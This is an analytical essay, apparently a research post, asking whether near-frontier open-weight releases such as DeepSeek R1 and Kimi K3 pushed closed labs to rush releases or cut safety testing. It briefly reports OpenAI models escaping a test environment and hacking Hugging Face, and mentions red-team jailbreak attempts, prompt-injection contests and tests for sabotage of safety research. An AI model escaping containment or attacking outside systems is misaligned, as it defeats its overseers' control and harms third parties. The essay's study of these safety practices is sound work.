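The large labs don't all want the same rules, which makes it less likely that they are pursuing regulatory capture together. In Massachusetts, Anthropic endorsed a bill that required independent testing every six months, while OpenAI endorsed a version without that requirement. If such tests mainly protected large labs, OpenAI would have had little reason to prefer the version without them.

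Sacks has interests too, since his venture firm, Craft Ventures, invests in technology start-ups. Gizmodo reports that he and the firm say they have sold large parts of their AI investments, but that questions about his position remain.

### What the "Pacing the Frontier" letter blames

On 28 July, employees of the leading labs published a letter of their own, *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it, and Willison counted 1,324 signatories on 2 August. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to devise ways of slowing AI development in case this becomes necessary, but they do not ask for a slowdown now.

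Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints the letter in full. The signatories mainly worry that automated AI research, which the labs believe may be close, could speed up progress until nobody can understand or control the results. They add that competition prevents any company or country from slowing down alone. They don't mention open weights, DeepSeek or Moonshot, and don't single out closed rivals either.

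*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the public comments that seventy signatories added. None of the comments mentions open-weight models. Three mention China, but only Alex Zhao of OpenAI describes an arms race with China as the main danger. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first stage of model training at Anthropic, writes that AI does more of the work every month and has greatly sped up the company's progress. Another signatory cites an incident earlier that month in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face.

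The signatories' silence about open weights is only weak evidence that open weights don't matter, because the letter was about automated research and only a small minority of staff signed it. Mowshowitz quotes one estimate that the signatories made up about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's. Still, the industry had been talking mainly about K3 for nearly two weeks, and anyone who thought it was forcing their lab to cut corners had an obvious chance to say so.

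Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the labs' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab does better by racing whatever the others do. Mowshowitz thinks it is closer to a stag hunt, in which each lab would slow down if it were sure the others would too. A trustworthy promise may be enough to get a slowdown in a stag hunt, while a prisoner's dilemma needs enforcement. Open-weight developers make either kind of agreement harder to reach, because Moonshot and DeepSeek could keep catching up if only the American closed labs slowed down.

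In a blog post translated by Zhang (2026) in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu writes that holding back would change nothing because other companies would develop their models anyway. He wants frontier AI to be open and cheap because he does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share it.

Labs can slow down on their own for short periods. Kahn reports that OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, and in November Anthropic announced a delay in training its next model.

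### Who says open weights make closed labs less careful?

Anthropic has come closest to making this claim as a company. In *2028* (2026), a policy paper published two months before K3, it predicts that if Chinese labs catch up with American ones or stay close behind, AI companies in both countries would probably feel more pressure to release models quickly, "without taking prudent pre-deployment safety measures". Governments might also hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

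The paper's evidence concerns Chinese labs' safety practices. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations by 2025. When testers used a common jailbreak, a version of R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures support the claim that open models can be misused, but they don't show that Anthropic or OpenAI tested less because of them. Anthropic also uses the prediction to argue for policies that it says could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. Such a lead would give Anthropic more time to test its models and to charge premium prices.

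Employees have spoken more strongly about carelessness, without blaming open weights. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic writes in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that the pace of AI "puts pressure on labs to cut corners on safety". Jon Wolverton of Google has the impression that competition leads all the labs to minimise their work on catastrophic risks. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic over what he saw as an irresponsible race with OpenAI.

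| Who | Source of the pressure | Basis for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio | a closer race after DeepSeek | reasoning about incentives |
| Ledeatte | competition after DeepSeek | forecast |
| Anthropic | Chinese labs close to the frontier | forecast |
| Hadfield | the pace of AI | personal observation |
| Wolverton | competition among labs | personal impression |
| Coxon | the race between Anthropic and OpenAI | experience at Anthropic |

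The employees' accounts deserve some weight because they reflect badly on their own industry, and Coxon gave up his job. But none of these three statements identifies a test that a lab shortened or cancelled. The people who connect the pressure to DeepSeek or to Chinese labs were making predictions, while those who have worked at a lab blame the pace of AI or competition in general.

Events after K3 partly support Anthropic's prediction about governments. Sacks used K3 to argue against approval of new models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said the United States couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Yet within about two weeks of K3's release, the White House had sent OpenAI, Anthropic and Google a draft system for testing frontier models, so the government moved towards more testing despite a strong open rival.

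Sam Altman of OpenAI gave the clearest acknowledgement by any head of a closed lab that an open release had changed the lab's plans. After R1 came out, he promised to bring some releases forward, but he did not say whether OpenAI would test those models less.

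## Did closed labs release sooner or test less?

In a post on 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, Altman called R1 "an impressive model" and promised, "We will pull up some releases." BGR reproduced the post.

Outsiders can judge whether OpenAI and other labs hurried by comparing each release date with the lab's earlier plans and its usual interval between models. Judging whether a lab tested less requires separate evidence, because it can skip tests and still release on schedule, or release late and leave its testers only the last few days before release.

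### OpenAI's releases after R1

OpenAI released o3-mini, its first new reasoning model after R1, on 31 January, as it had promised in December. Altman also said in December that the full-size o3 would come "shortly after that", VentureBeat reported. On 17 January, three days before R1, he wrote that OpenAI had finalised o3-mini and would release it in about two weeks, according to BGR's *Forget DeepSeek AI, When Is ChatGPT O3-Mini Coming Out?* The arrangements for outside testing also predate R1. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited researchers to apply by 10 January for access to its next models.

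R1 may have influenced how much access OpenAI gave people to o3-mini. BGR reports that Altman promised the model to free users on 23 January, three days after R1 came out, and a few days later promised subscribers 100 queries a day. DeepSeek was offering R1 for free in its own app at the time. Giving users more access costs a lab money but does not shorten its tests.

Two days after o3-mini, OpenAI launched deep research, a tool that searches the web for up to half an hour and writes a report. OpenAI had not announced a date for it, so it is the most likely of these releases to have come early. But it launched only six days after Altman's post, and OpenAI had already trained the model on browsing tasks made for the purpose. R1 is therefore very unlikely to have prompted the project, though it could have changed the launch date.

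The full-size o3 came later than planned. TweakTown's *Sam Altman backpedals on release of o3, shortly after de-hyping 'superintelligence' claims* reports that in February OpenAI dropped the separate launch and decided to build o3's abilities into GPT-5. OpenAI later reversed that decision and released o3 on 16 April, 75 days after o3-mini. The previous two gaps between its reasoning models were 84 and 57 days, so OpenAI was keeping roughly its usual pace.

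### Anthropic and Google after R1

Anthropic showed no sign of speeding up its releases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out on 24 February 2025, 125 days after the previous Sonnet, which had come out 124 days after the one before it.

Google did speed up. It announced Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, three and a half months after the first 2.0 model, while the step from Gemini 1.5 to 2.0 had taken ten months. However, the general release of Gemini 2.0 Flash, promised for January, was a few days late. A Google product manager told TechCrunch that the faster pace was part of an effort to keep up with the industry. That could include DeepSeek, but OpenAI had been ahead of Google in reasoning models since September 2024, and we can't separate the effects of the two competitors from one short interval.

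| Release in 2025 | Days after R1 | Compared with the plan or the usual gap | Safety report |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, 31 January | 11 | on schedule | same day |
| Deep research, 2 February | 13 | no earlier date announced | 23 days later |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 February | 35 | usual gap | same day |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25 March | 64 | much shorter gap | 22 days later |
| o3, 16 April | 86 | later than planned | same day |

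### Two late safety reports

When labs release a new model, they usually publish a system card, a report on the tests they ran and the risks they found. OpenAI launched deep research without one. The next day, it added a note to *Introducing deep research* (2025) saying that it had tested the model and rated it a medium risk. It promised to publish a system card when it extended access from Pro subscribers, who paid the most, to the much larger group on the Plus plan.

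OpenAI published its *Deep Research System Card* (2025) on 25 February, the day Plus users got access to deep research and 23 days after Pro subscribers did. According to the card, OpenAI did its main safety tests before the Pro launch, then did more human and automated testing of selected risks before the Plus launch. OpenAI also disclosed in the card that the model was its first to reach medium risk in cybersecurity.

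*We're in Deep Research*, a commentary from that month, accuses OpenAI of releasing o3 by stealth, in a limited form, "well before it was ready". Deep research did run on an early version of o3, more than two months before o3's own release. A more favourable interpretation is that OpenAI started with a small group to find problems before most customers had access. Both may be true. Outsiders can't tell from the published results which tests OpenAI had finished by 2 February, so the delay in publishing them is better evidence of late disclosure than of missing tests.

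Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost as late. Google called the first version experimental and said it had already tested that version for safety. In early April, TechCrunch found that Google had not published a report for Gemini 2.0 Flash either, even though that model was generally available. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April and published no system card for it, saying it was not a frontier model.

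Two of the five releases in the table came without a safety report, and both labs justified this by saying the launch was limited or experimental. This practice lets a lab respond to a rival before finishing its safety report. Nothing in the record connects it to R1 in particular.

### Days instead of months

A Financial Times article of 11 April 2025, five days before o3's release, gives the most direct evidence of shorter testing. It reported that OpenAI had given testers six months with GPT-4, but gave its staff and outside groups only days with its newest models. Chivers (2025), in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, and several other journalists summarised the article. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quoted one current tester as saying, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less".

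The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* describes two further complaints:

- OpenAI had promised to test how dangerous a model could become if someone fine-tuned it, meaning trained it further for a harmful purpose such as making biological weapons. It had done this only with older, less capable models. Its report on o3-mini gave such a result for GPT-4o and none for newer models.
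- Some tests used checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved before its training is complete. A former employee called it bad practice to release a model that differs from the one the testers examined.

OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests faster, that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models, and that no standard requires tests with fine-tuning. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

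The reply about automation is partly convincing, because a shorter test can cover as much if software can run in a day what people once did by hand in a month. But it doesn't address the testers' complaint that they lacked resources, or explain why OpenAI had not fine-tuned its newer models. The comparison with GPT-4 is also a little unfair to OpenAI, because GPT-4 was a much larger advance into unfamiliar capabilities than o3 was. And OpenAI had invited outside researchers in December to apply for early access, so some may have had longer with o3 than the article suggests.

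The sources said that OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI, and did not list DeepSeek as a cause. Meta published the weights of its models, so their account includes some open-weight competition, but Google and xAI sold closed models.

The complaints also predate R1. OpenAI's o1, released in full in December 2024, was among the models without published fine-tuning results. Windows Central connects the article with an earlier report of rushed tests on GPT-4o, released eight months before R1, and with the departure of Jan Leike, OpenAI's former head of alignment, who had said safety was losing out to "shiny products". R1 may have added to the pressure, but OpenAI was already under enough pressure to cut testing time.

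The week OpenAI released o3, Fortune (2025) reported that the company had given itself permission to relax some safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without similar ones.

### Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026, eight days after Moonshot launched K3. On K3's launch day, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that Moonshot would publish the weights on 27 July, so Anthropic knew its own release would come just before them.

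But Opus 5 was due at about that time anyway. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 4.5 With Improved Coding and Agent Capabilities* (2025), and Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *Claude Opus 4.8*. Counting versions 4.6 and 4.7, that is three upgrades in 185 days, or one every 62 days on average. Opus 5 followed after 57 days. If K3 made Anthropic hurry, the release came only about five days sooner than average, which is well within the normal variation.

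Anthropic was also releasing models so often that a launch soon after K3 was quite likely by chance. According to The Next Web's *Claude Opus 5 matches Fable on coding at half the price*, Anthropic released Fable 5 in early June and Sonnet 5 at the end of that month, both between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The average gap between these four releases was 19 days. On a random day in that period, there was about a 40% chance that Anthropic would release a model within the next eight days.

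Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* compares the new model mainly with the company's earlier models and does not mention K3. Anthropic priced Opus 5 the same as Opus 4.8.

### Google and OpenAI after K3

Google's response is harder to assess. Taboga counts Gemini 3.6 Flash, a fast model, among the responses to K3, but gives no release date and no evidence of an earlier plan. Google's larger model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was months late, according to reports from the day K3 came out. If K3 had put Google under extreme pressure to release its best work, Gemini 3.5 Pro would have been the obvious model to release.

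OpenAI slowed down. On 18 August, it disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold, in addition to the two-week pause in training after the attack on Hugging Face. Its next major model, Astra, was still unreleased 33 days after K3. OpenAI had decided on 7 August that Astra might have reached "critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its safety rules, and had tightened its monitoring of the model. It acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research".

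These are OpenAI's own statements, and a company has reasons to present a delay as prudence. But stopping training is expensive, and K3 gave OpenAI a commercial reason to continue. At least in this case, a security failure and a dangerous test result influenced a lab's schedule more than a strong open-weight rival did.

### Do labs keep finished models in reserve?

Because K3 and Opus 5 came out in quick succession, some commentators suspected that American labs hold back finished models until a rival catches up. Taboga mentions the idea and notes that no public evidence confirms it.

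Whether a lab holds tested models in reserve matters for safety because a reserve would let it respond quickly to a rival without cutting any tests. Suppose, with invented dates, that a lab finishes testing a model on 1 July and plans to sell it from 1 August. A rival appears on 16 July, and the lab releases its model on 24 July, about a week early but with all its tests complete. Now suppose that the lab finished training the model only on 10 July and had planned four weeks of tests. Releasing it on 24 July cuts the testing time in half. The release date is the same in both cases, so customers can't tell from it whether the lab cut its testing.

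To confirm that a lab holds finished models in reserve, outsiders would need to know when training ended, when the lab approved the model for release, and why it then waited. Outside testers could help by publishing the date they received the final version. Internal messages disclosed in a lawsuit would be better evidence. The suspicion that a lab keeps a reserve would also grow if it repeatedly released models within days of its rivals' launches, regardless of its usual interval between releases.

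The information Anthropic has published about Opus 5 suggests that it did not hold the finished model for long before releasing it. The model's knowledge extends to May 2026, which left Anthropic between eight and twelve weeks to complete the training, test the model and prepare the launch. Anthropic also had a stronger model, Mythos 5, but had restricted access to it because of its hacking ability, so it could not release that model to general users whenever a competitor appeared.

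### How Anthropic tested Opus 5

Anthropic published a system card of more than 190 pages on the day it released Opus 5. Much of the work behind the card must have started before K3. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had access to early checkpoints for its hacking tests and to a later one to test whether the model would sabotage safety research. Anthropic also tried out successive versions with its own staff and selected customers.

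Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) doesn't state how long the institute had access. It reports that two contractors tried to get past the model's safeguards, Trajectory Labs for roughly 100 hours and 10a Labs for 16. Trajectory Labs completed one of the harmful test tasks but found no general method of attack, and 10a Labs completed none of the tasks. These hours are hard to compare with the "days" in the Financial Times article. If they are totals across all testers, 100 hours could be two and a half weeks of work for one person or two and a half days for a team of five.

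Anthropic left out or postponed several things:

- Earlier cards included results from a live contest in which outsiders try to trick the model with malicious instructions hidden in web pages or files. The contest for Opus 5 was "still being set up" at release.
- The card covers the model's behaviour when it directs other AI agents only thinly. Anthropic had asked Mythos 5 to review a draft, and the review listed this as a main shortcoming. Anthropic plans to add such tests in future.
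- Anthropic allows itself to skip its most laborious studies, such as trials of how much a model helps people with dangerous tasks, when a model does not advance the frontier. It judged Opus 5 to be no more capable overall than Fable 5.
- The contractors attacked an earlier version of the model. Anthropic is confident that the results apply to the final one, much as OpenAI was about its checkpoints in 2025.

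Of the omissions, the missing contest looks most like haste, since Anthropic had run it for earlier models and evidently meant to run it again. A few more weeks would probably have been enough. But Anthropic disclosed the omission and ran automated versions of the same kind of attack, in which Opus 5 did much better than Opus 4.8. K3 can't have shortened testing by much, since the interval was 57 days instead of 62, unless Anthropic had planned an unusually long test.

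### The "code red" after Gemini 3

The clearest case of a lab changing its plans is OpenAI's reaction to a strong model from a closed rival. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. About two weeks later, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. He told them to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and postponed other projects, including advertising and agents for shopping and health.

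OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, 29 days after GPT-5.1. The gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 had been 97 days. The Verge reported that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.2 later in the month but moved it forward because of competition. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said the company had worked on the model for months and denied that the code red was the reason it came out that week. Even if The Verge's account is right, the release moved by a few weeks at most. OpenAI published its safety report on release day, so there is evidence of an earlier launch but not of less testing.

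| Rival's release | Response | Days later | Evidence that the lab changed the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (open) | o3-mini | 11 | none, as OpenAI had set the date in December |
| DeepSeek R1 (open) | Deep research | 13 | Altman's general promise of earlier releases |
| Gemini 3 Pro (closed) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 | none |
| Gemini 3 Pro (closed) | GPT-5.2 | 23 | The Verge's report, which OpenAI partly disputed |
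| Kimi K3 (open) | Claude Opus 5 | 8 | none |

Anthropic released Opus 4.5 sooner after the closed Gemini 3 Pro than it released Opus 5 after the open K3. If Opus 5 was a hurried answer to K3, then by the same reasoning Opus 4.5 was a hurried answer to Gemini 3 Pro, and open weights would have no special effect.

A closed rival might cause more alarm, perhaps because it is more likely to draw users away. Gemini 3 Pro was a finished service from a company with billions of users, and OpenAI had already been losing business customers to Anthropic and Google. R1 and K3 were more of a threat to prices than to ChatGPT's daily user numbers.

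This conclusion is tentative because it rests on only three rival releases. OpenAI slowed its training in the weeks after K3, so a near-frontier open-weight release doesn't always make closed labs rush. But three cases are too few to establish the average effect, and they can't rule out a shift of a few days, since the intervals between a lab's models often vary by several weeks. If labs now expect a strong open-weight model every few months, they may also have gradually shortened the tests for all their models, and comparing dates around any single release would not reveal that.

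### gpt-oss

OpenAI also responded to open-weight rivals by publishing weights itself. Soon after R1 came out, Altman said OpenAI was "on the wrong side of history" and needed a new open-source strategy (Fortune, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’*, 2025). By April, the company was planning an open model. It had previously argued against releasing one, partly because Chinese companies might use the technology. An expert quoted by Fortune (2025) doubted that DeepSeek was the main reason for the change and thought OpenAI would lose influence and goodwill among developers if it stayed closed.

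On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models in about five years. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) notes that OpenAI approved the release in part because the models were weaker than the best closed ones. OpenAI released the closed GPT-5 two days later, so it could compete for developers who wanted open weights without giving away its best model.

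OpenAI first planned this release for early summer, then for mid-July, and then postponed it again to run more safety tests. Altman explained that OpenAI could not take the weights back once they were out.

OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss included a kind that, according to the Financial Times, the company had neglected for its newer closed models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it. They trained one version on biological threats, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking challenges. Both remained less capable than o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "high" level of risk in both areas. In biology, the fine-tuned model was slightly more capable than existing open-weight models.

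OpenAI's researchers compared gpt-oss both with a fixed standard of danger and with models that rivals had already published. The second comparison makes each new release easier to justify as open-weight models get stronger, because the new release adds less to what an attacker can already download. But competition from open-weight models had also led OpenAI to spend several extra weeks testing a model for misuse.

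## What safety rules and safety budgets show

OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because rivals had already published models almost as capable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each included a similar comparison with rivals' models in their safety frameworks, the published rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs before the lab trains it further or releases it. A lab usually has to change a public document to relax such a rule. Outsiders can therefore use the frameworks to track what a lab has promised, but not what it spends on safety.

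### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI published its clause on 15 April 2025, twelve weeks after DeepSeek R1 and the day before o3. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to meet four conditions:

1. Confirm that the risks have really changed.
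2. Acknowledge the adjustment publicly.
3. Judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. Keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

OpenAI's requirements apply to dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement. A model with "High" capability in one of these areas needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development.

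An open-weight release could meet the trigger more easily than a closed one. Many of a closed model's safeguards are filters that run on the developer's servers, and these don't come with the weights. Users can also retrain the model to stop refusing. An open-weight model with High capability would therefore almost certainly lack comparable safeguards. The fourth condition is also easy to meet, since nearly any safeguard on a closed model protects better than one that users can remove.

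So the third condition matters most, and whether it holds depends on how far behind the open model is. Suppose, using invented figures, that the yearly chance of a severe AI-assisted attack is 1% when every capable model is well guarded and 3% if OpenAI drops one of its safeguards. If a rival has already published an equally dangerous model, the chance is already 3%, and OpenAI adds almost nothing by dropping the safeguard. If the published model is weaker and raises the chance only to 2%, OpenAI would still add a percentage point.

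A near-frontier open release can make a weaker safeguard easier to justify, even if the lab has lost no customers and is in no hurry. This justification has some basis, because a safeguard protects less when attackers can avoid it by downloading another model. But a lab that wants to save money or please its users has an incentive to judge the open model as dangerous as its own.

Fortune reported that critics singled out the clause when it appeared, but OpenAI is not publicly known to have used it. OpenAI's explanation of the clause mentions neither DeepSeek nor open weights, and after Kimi K3 the company tightened its monitoring of Astra. A lab can also narrow its rules without citing a rival. In the same update, OpenAI moved the risk of AI persuasion out of the framework and said it would handle it by other means. OpenAI has since published a separate governance framework for Californian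 and European law, and says the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach.

### What Anthropic made conditional

Anthropic changed its rules more. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. That commitment did not depend on what other developers did.

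Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the second group "unilaterally" because of a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful developer stopped while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation had not yet arisen.

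Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the change by telling Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer.

Anthropic's policy rewrite is the clearest case of a closed lab weakening a written safety commitment because of competition, but it is poor evidence about the effect of open weights. It came more than a year after R1 and five months before K3, and neither Kaplan's remark nor the policy's reasoning distinguishes open rivals from closed ones. OpenAI and Google were closer rivals to Anthropic than any open-weight developer was.

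Anthropic kept some of its commitments. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic still promises a minimum level of protection against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. That protection includes classifiers, separate models that check for dangerous requests and answers. The promise would still apply if an open-weight model helped people make such weapons.

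The firmest promises to delay now depend on competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by their effect on AI research. Models qualify if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. They also qualify if AI progress has doubled in speed, automated research is plausibly a large part of the reason, and it seems likely to speed up progress further. Doubling means making two years' normal progress in one, so if the effective scale of AI training normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold.

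| Situation | What Anthropic promises | What a near-frontier open-weight rival could change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead in highly capable models | to delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | the promise lapses if the rival will soon have such a model |
| All competitors with such models have strong safety measures | to match or exceed them, delaying if necessary | one rival with weak measures is enough to stop the promise applying |
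| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay | little |

An open-weight developer would find it very hard to meet the standard in the second row. For models this capable, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that even teams backed by powerful states could not use them to cause catastrophic harm. A developer that has given such teams the weights can hardly make that argument unless the model lacks the dangerous abilities. A single open release at this level could therefore free Anthropic from both promises to delay.

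Anthropic has made this reasoning harder to use. If it wants to go ahead mainly because other developers' models are already dangerous, it has to publish a comparison with those competitors and describe its efforts to warn the public. Normally the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decide, but in this case the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, both have to approve. Anthropic also says it may pause in situations that the table does not cover.

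These promises became more than hypothetical in November 2026, when Anthropic told investors in an amendment to its prospectus that it had met the threshold for automated research (Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, it said with some uncertainty that this model had not met the threshold.

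METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by mid-July. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Anthropic gave it access to unpublished data. But according to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not yet crossed the threshold.

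Whether Anthropic now has to delay depends on how close its competitors are. OpenAI said in September that it had built an automated research intern, so a closed rival may be enough to put Anthropic outside the first row of the table. K3 and its successors matter less here, unless one of them can speed up AI research as much as the best closed models do.

### Google DeepMind's version

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* states as a general principle that the company's safeguards would protect society effectively "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". Unlike OpenAI's clause, this sentence does not specify conditions that would trigger a change. Google could later cite it as a reason for doing less, but the sentence does not commit Google to announcing that it has done so.

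Open weights directly affect one kind of safeguard, the protection of weights against theft. Suppose a lab spends $200 million a year to keep a dangerous model from being stolen, and developers elsewhere release the weights of equally dangerous models three months after each of its releases. The spending then keeps each new ability away from thieves for three months. If the open models took two years to catch up, the same money would protect each ability for eight times as long. With a three-month gap, the lab would still want to protect its weights for commercial reasons, but it would have less reason to pay for the most expensive measures.

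There is no sign in the framework that Google has dropped a safeguard because of an open-weight model.

### What is public about safety budgets

There are no consistent public data on the main labs' safety staff, spending or computing power from before R1 to after K3, though such data would answer the question most directly. The available evidence is a handful of promises, isolated figures and outside ratings.

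OpenAI made the most specific promise in July 2023, when it said it would give 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to a new team working on how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, said the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that OpenAI repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and never gave it anything close to the promised amount.

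All of this happened at least eight months before R1. OpenAI neglected a safety budget without pressure from a near-frontier open-weight reasoning model, so a cut made after such a release would not by itself show that the release caused it.

The pledge also covered a fixed amount of computing power, a fifth of what OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, so OpenAI could keep it while committing a shrinking share of its total. Once OpenAI had ten times as much computing power, the same amount would be 2% of the total.

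A safety budget can also grow while shrinking as a share of revenue. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold in the year to September 2026. If it had spent a hypothetical 10% of revenue on safety at the start of that year and then increased the budget sixfold, the share would have fallen to about 5%. Whether that is an improvement depends on the kind of safety work. A test for biological risk costs about the same however many customers the lab has, so the larger budget would pay for many more tests. But monitoring a model's use becomes more expensive as use grows. If use grew as fast as revenue, the lab would have half as much money to monitor each conversation.

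Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing the risks of AI. That is too vague to show whether the share has changed over time. There is also no agreed definition of safety work, so two labs with the same staff could report very different safety budgets. For example, training a model to refuse dangerous requests makes it safer, but the same kind of training also makes it more useful to paying customers. Similarly, better security protects both the public and the lab's trade secrets.

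Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic has moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that build and run its most capable models to projects such as alignment, which means getting AI systems to act as people intend. The transfer adds people to safety work and takes them away from the race. It is hard to judge how large a shift this is without knowing the size of the teams, since a hundred people would be 20% of a group of 500 but 5% of a group of 2,000. It is also unclear how long they will stay.

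The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, grades labs on their safety practices. In December 2024, the month before R1, it gave Anthropic a C and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a D+ each. A year later, Anthropic and OpenAI had a C+ and Google DeepMind had a C. These grades are some evidence against a general collapse in safety after R1. But they depend heavily on what labs publish, and the institute changed its criteria between editions, so they are weak evidence about safety spending.

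### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, four months after Moonshot published K3's weights, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Amodei said the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no incident prompted the decision.

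Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making AI more capable.

A lab under pressure from close rivals should be reluctant to do any of this. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei writes that American labs are "rarely more than 6-12 months ahead of Chinese models". A six-week pause is 12% to 23% of such a lead, and 45% of the 93-day gap that Raschka measured in early December. If the delay carries through to the release date, Anthropic is giving up a large part of its lead.

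Some readers doubted that the delay was real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and would spend the time on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out, because Anthropic has not published its training schedule, but the transfer of staff makes it less likely. A false statement would also be risky for a company that had just listed its shares and had many employees worried enough to expose it.

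Another commenter guessed that Anthropic could wait because American labs had made distillation harder and Chinese developers were falling behind. Raschka's measurements do little to support this guess, since Kimi K3.1 Pro was closer to the frontier at its release than K3 had been.

The delay probably does little to slow AI as a whole. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The effect is probably so much shorter than six weeks because other labs keep training and Anthropic's own smaller-scale research continues. The estimate accompanies *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), which calls Dario's essay a step in the right direction but argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, and therefore an agreement with China.

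Anthropic could have made a real sacrifice even if the effect on the world was small. The sacrifice matters more for understanding how open-weight rivals affect a lab's choices, because it shows what the lab was willing to give up with a strong rival close behind.

Amodei treats foreign competitors as a limit on how far Anthropic can go. He rejects a complete stop, partly because he fears, as he said in July, that an authoritarian state will get ahead. That fear doesn't depend on whether Chinese developers publish their weights.

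Anthropic was also unusually well placed to wait, because it had raised more than $80 billion in its listing less than two weeks before. A smaller closed lab that needed a new model to stay in business might have decided differently. Anthropic itself might have delayed for longer if it had no rivals.

### What Anthropic told investors

A month before the announcement, Anthropic had given investors a different impression. Mowshowitz concluded from the original filing that slowing development "is not something they will do on their own". As he understood it, Anthropic would let independent evaluators work inside the company but wanted other measures to apply across the industry. He also thought the company was playing down the dangers and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

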